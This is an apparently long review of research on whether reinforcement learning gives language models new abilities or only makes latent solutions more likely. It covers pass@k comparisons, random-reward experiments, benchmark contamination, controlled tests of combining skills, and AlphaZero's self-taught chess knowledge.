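In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied reinforcement learning to them. For a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. When they fine-tuned a copy on written solutions before applying reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They conclude that the narrowing comes from the earlier fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning itself.

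That can't be the whole explanation, because for mathematics Yue and colleagues also started from base models without such fine-tuning. Qwen's pretraining data may have contained many worked solutions, though, which could have a similar effect. The range of k also matters. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries and a 72% chance in 256. A rise in pass@32 may therefore show only that the model finds rare solutions more often, and some curves in the experiments by Yue and colleagues crossed only at k in the hundreds.

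The results depended heavily on what the base model had already learned. Reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain much more than making the model four times as large, and copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally ended up higher after it. In the controlled tests of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) likewise found the largest gains where pretraining had given a model partial competence. Bansal and colleagues also report that results for some early copies depended on the random seed, and some runs didn't improve at all.

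### Similar gains from sampling alone

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling from the base model in a way that favors likely solutions should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling whole answers in proportion to p₀(y)^α. They used α = 4, so an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

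Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose the first step can be A, which leads to one solution with a probability of 0.40, or B, which leads to four solutions with a probability of 0.15 each. With α = 2, sharpening the first step alone weights A by 0.40² and B by 0.60², which gives B a 69% chance. Sharpening whole solutions weights A by 0.40² and B by 4 × 0.15², which gives A a 64% chance. Sharpening whole solutions therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

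Computing this distribution exactly would require listing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is under the base model. It repeats this many times as the answer grows, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method uses no reward or training data and does not change the weights.

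| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Sampling from p₀^α | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, the new method raised Qwen's score by 87% as much as GRPO did, and lowering the temperature alone raised it by 67% as much. The new method's pass@k was also higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1, and it matched the base model's at large k.

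This is the most direct evidence that these models already contained the solutions, because nothing else could have supplied them. It doesn't prove that GRPO reaches its results in the same way. The comparison for Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence about reinforcement learning at its best, since GRPO barely changed that model's mathematics score and made it worse at programming.

### Rewards that carry no information

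In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

Random rewards should do nothing on average, since an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues trace the effect they do have to a limit in GRPO called clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Clipping therefore blocks some of the increases for unlikely tokens but none for very likely ones, so training shifts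 the model towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes writing a solution as program code without running it. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%, and the scores rose with it.

The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. One explanation is that they lack a useful habit for the drift to amplify. Another, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, it completed no problems word for word.

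Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, beyond their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

They also found that part of the apparent gain comes from a low starting score. Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, and most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Baselines also vary widely between studies. For the same Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500, Cai and colleagues report 17.7% with one attempt, Yue and colleagues 34.5%, and Karan and Du 49.8%.

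Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can also help in uncontaminated settings, and notes that the problems it used for training aren't among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. This doesn't rebut the completion test, which concerned the problems in MATH500 itself. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, reports that Chen et al. also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to carry a signal. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

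Random rewards may still be useful as a test for latent abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy differed sharply between the two inputs, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction, which can bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then strengthen.

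### Model size and family

The reweighting formula holds for a model of any size, but the experiments cover a narrow range of models. The crossing pass@k curves come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and Bansal and colleagues used models with 1 and 4 billion. The large gains from random rewards appear mainly in Qwen2.5-Math. Contamination also affects the evidence from base models, because one that has memorised MATH500 will look as if it could already solve those problems, both at large k and when Karan and Du sample its most likely answers.

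Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that training at larger scale, with better exploration or with many rounds of feedback from an environment, might produce abilities beyond the base model's. The leading companies train far larger models for much longer, but they generally don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't make the same pass@k comparison.

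## Combining known skills: controlled tests of whether training adds an ability

Outside researchers rarely know what a model's pretraining data contained, so it is hard for them to tell whether reinforcement learning on mathematics taught the model anything. A solution that looks new may have been in the data, and a model that fails a problem may lack one small skill or many. Several research groups have therefore invented tasks that a model is very unlikely to have seen. They first teach the model the component skills, so they know which ones it has, and then test whether further training lets it combine them.

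### Invented functions with known parts

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters, and gave them names like func_16 that don't reveal what they do. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the output for a short input. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its own correct solutions. Afterwards, the model could apply most functions by name but had not practised combining them.

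Here is one of their test problems, with three functions:

func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function, func_2, removes the vowels and gives "htk". Then func_14 doubles each letter, giving "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, giving "hHtTkK". The model only changed the case of the original letters and answered "hToEk".

Yuan and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for a correct final string. They trained on one group of functions and tested on another, so the model had seen the test functions only one at a time. After training on single functions, it solved about 90% of single-function problems but less than 25% of two-function problems and almost none with three or more. Training on pairs raised its accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although it had never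 trained on problems that long.

The training method mattered as well as the problems. In a comparison run, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, and accuracy on three-function problems improved by less than 1%. This may be because such fine-tuning only imitates successes, while reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar difference in a small transformer that had learned to rewrite strings of symbols. Fine-tuning on correct samples helped early and then stalled, while reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

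Mathematics problems give similar evidence that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on individual skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Training on combinations seems to help with both combined and individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the improvement in individual skills.

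### What the string model learned

Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors on three-function problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the combination, as in the "hToEk" answer, and most of the others came from misreading how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common error was misapplying a single function.

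The string training also helped the model with a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18, for example, a player can reach 99 by computing 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers taught the model basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning only on the string problems. Accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was 17% without the string training, 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training that included pairs. A model that had the string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

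Yuan and colleagues think these results explain why base models catch up with trained ones in pass@k tests on mathematics. If a base model can already solve the problems with enough attempts, it has little need to learn anything else in training. As the number of attempts grew, the gap between their trained and untrained models shrank on string problems with one or two functions but widened on longer ones. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

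This is good evidence that training extended what the model could practically produce. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to combine functions from nothing, because it could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts. Part of its difficulty may also have come from the preparation. Llama could follow longer instructions before, but fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function examples may have taught the model to stop after one function. If so, reinforcement learning partly undid that effect. But fine-tuning on correct solutions to two-function problems did not undo it, as it should have if this explanation were right.

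The gain on longer problems also has more than one explanation. In *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora point out that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer inputs. A model that has learned to work through nested functions from the inside out may only need to repeat the same step more times when there are four of them. The transfer to Countdown is harder to explain this way, because those problems require choosing which numbers to combine and how.

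### Choosing between known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which solution methods a model knew. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 (so 7 + 5 = 1), and replaced the numbers with symbols that changed from problem to problem. In plain numbers, an evaluation problem might start with 7, add 3, add 10, multiply by 4 and ask for the result. The steps give 10, then 9, then 3, so the answer is 3. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result, and asks for the starting number.

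Both kinds can be solved forwards or backwards. Working forwards is natural for evaluation, because the model just carries out each step. For inversion it is easier to start from the result and undo the steps. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five steps. One copy saw only forward solutions, another only backward ones, and a third a random mixture. All three got about 80% of problems of this length right. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with six to nine steps:

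| Method taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

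Within about 40 training steps, the model that knew both methods learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. That model's overall accuracy reached at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither single-method model discovered the other method. On the problem type that didn't suit its method, each stayed close to 9%, the accuracy expected from guessing among eleven numbers.

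Strategy improvement is a different effect, in which the model gets better at carrying out a method it already knows. The clearest case is the backward-only model, whose accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. The gain required harder training problems; when the researchers trained it on problems as short as those in the worked solutions, its accuracy on longer ones fell.

Selection can also make a method look newly learned. In another run, 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, and the share of forward solutions rose to about 90%. The model hadn't learned anything new about the forward method, and it still solved inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may become common in reasoning models for the same reason.

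### When the model never samples a complete solution

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained problems together, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved accuracy if the worked solutions included some two-problem chains. It did not improve accuracy if they included only separate problems, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

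Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the two studies had different starting points. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems that their model could already sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of at least three parts and used a much smaller model, which may have produced no correctly worked chains to reinforce. Lucky guesses among eleven numbers would earn some rewards, but rewarding them wouldn't teach the model to pass a result from one part to the next.

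Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found a way around this that uses only the model's own answers. They trained a small transformer on string functions adapted from Yuan and colleagues' set, one or two at a time, and then moved to chains of four and five. To prepare the model for the longer chains, a simple program had it apply the first function, then gave it the output along with the next function, and so on to the end of the chain. The program then joined the steps into one worked solution. It computed none of the functions itself, so the model's mistakes stayed in the solutions. For chains of four, 87.5% of the 512 solutions were correct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They ran the same comparison with Qwen3.5-2B on Python programs that combine three functions.

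| Task | Initial model | Reinforcement learning alone | Warm-up alone | Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | Initial model, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, four functions | 0.2% | below 3% | 38.7% | 50.1% | 85.4% |
| Strings, five functions | 0.0% | 0% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 77.3% |
| Python, three functions | 3.3% | 54.3% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 92.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone had twice as many tokens as the combined method but still failed on the strings, where the model almost never produced a correct chain to reward. It did nearly as well as the combined method on Python, where the initial model sometimes succeeded.

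The last column shows that the initial model could already carry out most of these chains when a program gave it one step at a time. The warm-up therefore taught the model to do in one answer what it could already do in several, without adding any knowledge of the functions. Even after training, the model was less reliable in one answer than the initial model was when given separate steps. The model had also practised every pair of functions at the start, so this experiment doesn't show whether chaining could arise from practising single functions alone.

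### Learning from partial credit

A reward can also supply the missing guidance. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

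The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions did not improve its performance. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model improved on this measure, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved less than 1% of problems for about 450 more training steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole test set.

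The model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its initial success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. At the study's usual 768 answers per training step, 450 steps produce about 346,000 answers, so training can find solutions far too rare for the original test to detect. But training with the strict reward alone didn't find them. The model needed partial credit, which indicated which programs were closer to working, before it produced complete solutions.

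Sun and colleagues studied transfer mainly with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained on some settings improved on harder versions of the same problem, such as those with smaller containers and more frequent collisions. They also improved on combinations, such as a rotating ball-shaped object inside a rotating box after training on each kind of rotation separately. Performance fell as the problems became more complex. Problems that called for a qualitatively different solution were still the hardest, such as those where special starting conditions made the motion repeat perfectly. In *OMEGA*, too, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a mathematics problem required a new strategy.

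### Measuring whole solutions and their parts

If the result of training depends this much on the starting model, researchers could try to predict it beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements for this purpose. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of samples, much like accessible support. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each skill the solution needs when someone tells it which one to use. Together they suggest three regimes:

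- **Amplification:** the model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning should make these more frequent, with most of the gain at small numbers of attempts.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the component skills but rarely or never puts them together. It may need worked combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model produces no whole solutions and lacks at least one component skill. Someone has to teach it that skill before rewards are likely to help.

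A model could also solve whole problems while failing tests of the skills those problems are supposed to require. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. For example, the model may be using another method or may have memorised the answers.

The protocol has four steps, all of which come before the training whose effect it predicts:

1. Obtain a correct solution from a person, a stronger model or a program, and split it into component skills.
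2. Draw many answers from the model and compute pass@K for the largest practical K. Check some of the correct answers by hand for faulty reasoning.
3. Test each skill separately, giving the model the right intermediate result and telling it what to do. If qⱼ is its success rate on skill j, coverage is the lowest of these rates, c = minⱼ qⱼ, because one unreliable skill can spoil the whole solution.
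4. Choose thresholds for both measurements and assign each problem to a regime.

A further test shows where a model gets stuck. The researcher supplies the first t steps of a correct solution and measures the chance H(t) that the model completes the rest. The gap

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

is large if the model can finish a solution that it can't manage alone. That would fit a difficulty with combining skills, though it can also mean that the supplied steps were the hard ones.

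### A test on three small models

Qu tried the two main measurements on a task that used only two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

Qu fine-tuned three small language models on F alone or on both operations separately, and also gave some of them 100 or 300 worked combinations. Qu then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new combinations before and after reinforcement learning.

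| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

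After learning F and G, all three models could do each one separately almost perfectly, but none solved a single test combination in 64 attempts. Two of them stayed at zero after reinforcement learning, which agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result. Gemma improved. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

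When a model rarely produced whole solutions at first, training also increased the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. For the Qwen3 model that had learned both operations and seen 100 combinations, pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%. With 300 combinations, pass@64 started at 89.3%, and most of the gain was in single-attempt accuracy. Depending on what the model had learned beforehand, a pass@k study could therefore find either expansion or only reweighting, even with the same model family, task and training method.

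Full-solution support was a good predictor when measured on the problems used for training, but primitive coverage was a weaker one. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations scored about 0% on G alone, so they have almost no coverage under the protocol. Yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them considerably. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage improves prediction. The thresholds are also a matter of choice, and splitting a real mathematics problem into component skills is much harder than listing F and G.

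### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as a new skill if it combines existing abilities so that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. There is good reason to accept this definition. Qu's models show that a model can have every component skill and still be unable to use them together, so combining them must require something more. In the string experiments, that additional ability also transferred to Countdown. A stricter standard would also rule out too much. Every computer program combines a small set of basic instructions, and every proof combines known rules of inference, yet few people would say that someone who knows the rules can already prove the theorems.

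The counterargument is that what training adds may be small and already available by other means. Shin and colleagues' initial model solved 0.2% of four-function problems by itself, but 85.4% when a very simple program with no knowledge of the functions passed its results from one step to the next. If elicitation includes scaffolds like this program, the ability to get the right string was latent, and training only taught the model to organise the steps itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise saw methods selected and improved during reinforcement learning, but never invented.

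Both arguments can be right about the same model because they concern different abilities. Before training, the model could get the answer if someone else organised the steps, but it could not organise them itself. This difference matters more when the steps are harder to organise. A nested-function problem already shows the order of the steps, so anyone could supply the scaffold. In a difficult proof, finding the right sequence of known steps is most of the work, so a scaffold that supplied it would give the model the proof.

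The Manufactoria puzzles are more like the proof than the nested functions. The problem doesn't list the steps, and the initial model found no solution in thousands of attempts, so the case that training created the ability to solve them is stronger. Testing the initial model on parts of a finished program, as in Qu's protocol, would show how much of that ability it already had.

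## AlphaZero: abilities that a system develops through its own play

Most of the models in these experiments had already been pretrained, so their weights could have held part of what they needed for a new task from the start. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with random weights. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice about strategy. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match after training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

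The untrained network gave every opening move roughly the same probability. If it chose at random among 25 moves each turn, it would produce a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^56 attempts, so it couldn't play well in any practical number of attempts. An untrained program that knows the rules could in principle find the best move by checking every possible continuation, but no computer could finish that search. AlphaZero's skill at chess is therefore a clear case of capability creation.

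### How search improves the network

For a position s, AlphaZero's network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where θ stands for the weights, p gives each possible move a probability, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Search:** The program explores possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that have a high probability under p, have led to good values of v so far, or have had few visits. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
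2. **Play:** The program chooses moves for both sides using π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z.
3. **Update:** Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss trains v to predict the result, the second trains p to match the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next searches.

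Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 30% to a quiet move, but the capture loses the queen two moves later. The network's probabilities in the current position may not reflect this loss, even though it correctly rates the later position, without the queen, as bad. The search reaches that later position and shifts its visits to the quiet move. If the quiet move gets 700 of 800 visits, its training target is 87.5%. Without search, the network would have only its own 30% to learn from. After the update, the next search starts from better probabilities and can give more visits to promising lines.

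At first v is random too, so the earliest useful information comes from the results of finished games. Self-play provides this information even when the program plays badly, because its opponent is equally bad and some games still end in a win. RLVR provides no such information when a language model fails every attempt at a mathematics problem.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but trained a separate network for each game. Each network therefore has only the skill it developed in its own games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

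### Dating what the network learned

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how this skill developed. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved checkpoints (copies of the network) during training. They then trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from the activations of each layer at each checkpoint. Some concepts came from the formula Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote 116 others, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They tested every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, so changes in a probe's accuracy had to come from changes in the network.

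They also fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's v from a few of these concepts, to see which ones its evaluations followed. Together with its choice of opening moves, this gives a rough timeline:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space began to predict v |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict v |
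| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned most of what it would learn about material |
| About 32,000 | Probes began to read many concepts much more accurately |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network came to favour standard human openings |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books |

Probing the finished network shows that these concepts are readable, and probing earlier checkpoints narrows down when each became so. For many concepts, the probes did badly on both baselines, the untrained network and the raw board position. Since the network had trained only on its own games, the knowledge must have come from those games. A similar series of checkpoints from a language model could show whether a concept became readable during pretraining or during later reinforcement learning.

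A probe on the finished network can also miss information that a probe on an earlier checkpoint finds. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. The network may have discarded the information after using it, encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't read, or come to value material differently from Stockfish.

The probes show only correlation, but AlphaZero's play changed over the same period. The checkpoint at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, looked at games between the checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the earlier version understood material only crudely, while the later one understood it well. In his view, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

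The exact step numbers depend on the training settings. In an earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the researchers note that the openings would change at a different step if the program updated the network used for self-play more or less often.

Some of what AlphaZero learned also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. In two of four runs, AlphaZero gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and in the remaining two it gave nearly as much to the alternative. The rules were the same each time, so these preferences must have come from the random starting weights and the games AlphaZero happened to play in each run.

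### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people might not have, whereas McGrath and colleagues looked for ones that people already had. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late checkpoints of different strength disagreed about the best move, since those positions probably involved something the network had learned late.

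For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They looked for a vector w in the network's activations that satisfied

minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and a rejected line, respectively. Minimising ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, makes most of them zero, so the vector uses few entries to describe something that the chosen line has more of. To find plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

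Many of these vectors would describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier checkpoint that rarely chose the same moves as the final network in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
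- **Is it new to people?** They tried to reconstruct each vector from the patterns of activations that human games produce in the network, and then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

The first filter also roughly shows how much self-play AlphaZero needed to learn the concepts. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network played such positions as well as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

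Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

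| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

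This is promising evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The test of the student network included a comparison with random positions, but the test of the grandmasters did not. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

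The evidence that AlphaZero itself uses the new vectors is also indirect. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that adding vectors for known strategic themes to the network's activations could make it better at puzzles on those themes. That test supports the general method, but it used themes people had already named.

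AlphaZero played these moves in ordinary games, so its ability to play them was not latent. But people did not understand the ideas behind the moves. AlphaZero had learned the ability during training, the researchers later found a way to describe part of it, and the grandmasters then seem to have learned some of it themselves.

### Opponents that create new problems

Self-play can also lead to skills that have little use until an opponent improves. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the obstacles. The researchers identified six such phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt.

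The order of these phases is evidence that the seekers learned to use ramps in response to the hiders' walls, since using a ramp to get over a wall brings little reward until someone has built one. The researchers had set only the game's simple objective.

Baker and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning such agents on new tasks to measure what they have learned. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents trained to explore for its own sake. As in relearning tests, the comparison with random weights shows how much the earlier training helped.

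### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also generate its own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes small programming problems and learns by trying to solve them. In some, it must work out a program's output. In others, it must find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Software runs the proposed code to find the correct answers and to check that the code is valid, safe and consistent in its results.

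"Zero" here means that the method uses no outside collection of problems. It still requires a pretrained model that can already write code, because a network with random weights would write nonsense and the software would reject almost all of it. Training could therefore improve the model by making existing solutions more likely, by combining known skills, or by producing new knowledge of how programs behave. New learning is possible because running the code supplies information from outside the model, much as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. To measure how much new learning occurred, researchers would have to compare the model with its base version over many attempts, as in the studies of mathematical reasoning.

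*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* describes a method that resembles AlphaZero's self-play in that the same model can propose test tasks and attempt them, but it involves no training, so the model's abilities don't change. The paper reports thousands of capabilities in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and its automated scoring largely agreed with human judgments. If developers then trained a model on its successful answers, its weights would change, and they would again have to ask whether any improvement was newly learned or already latent.

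### A new theorem from an unnamed model

In October and November 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated proofs about how fast large matrices (square tables of numbers) can be multiplied. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's October paper lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. The November paper gave a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and OpenAI formalized this result in the proof checker Lean.

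Several outside researchers have re-proved the October result, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explains it. The proofs are new, but the model's ability to find them may be older.

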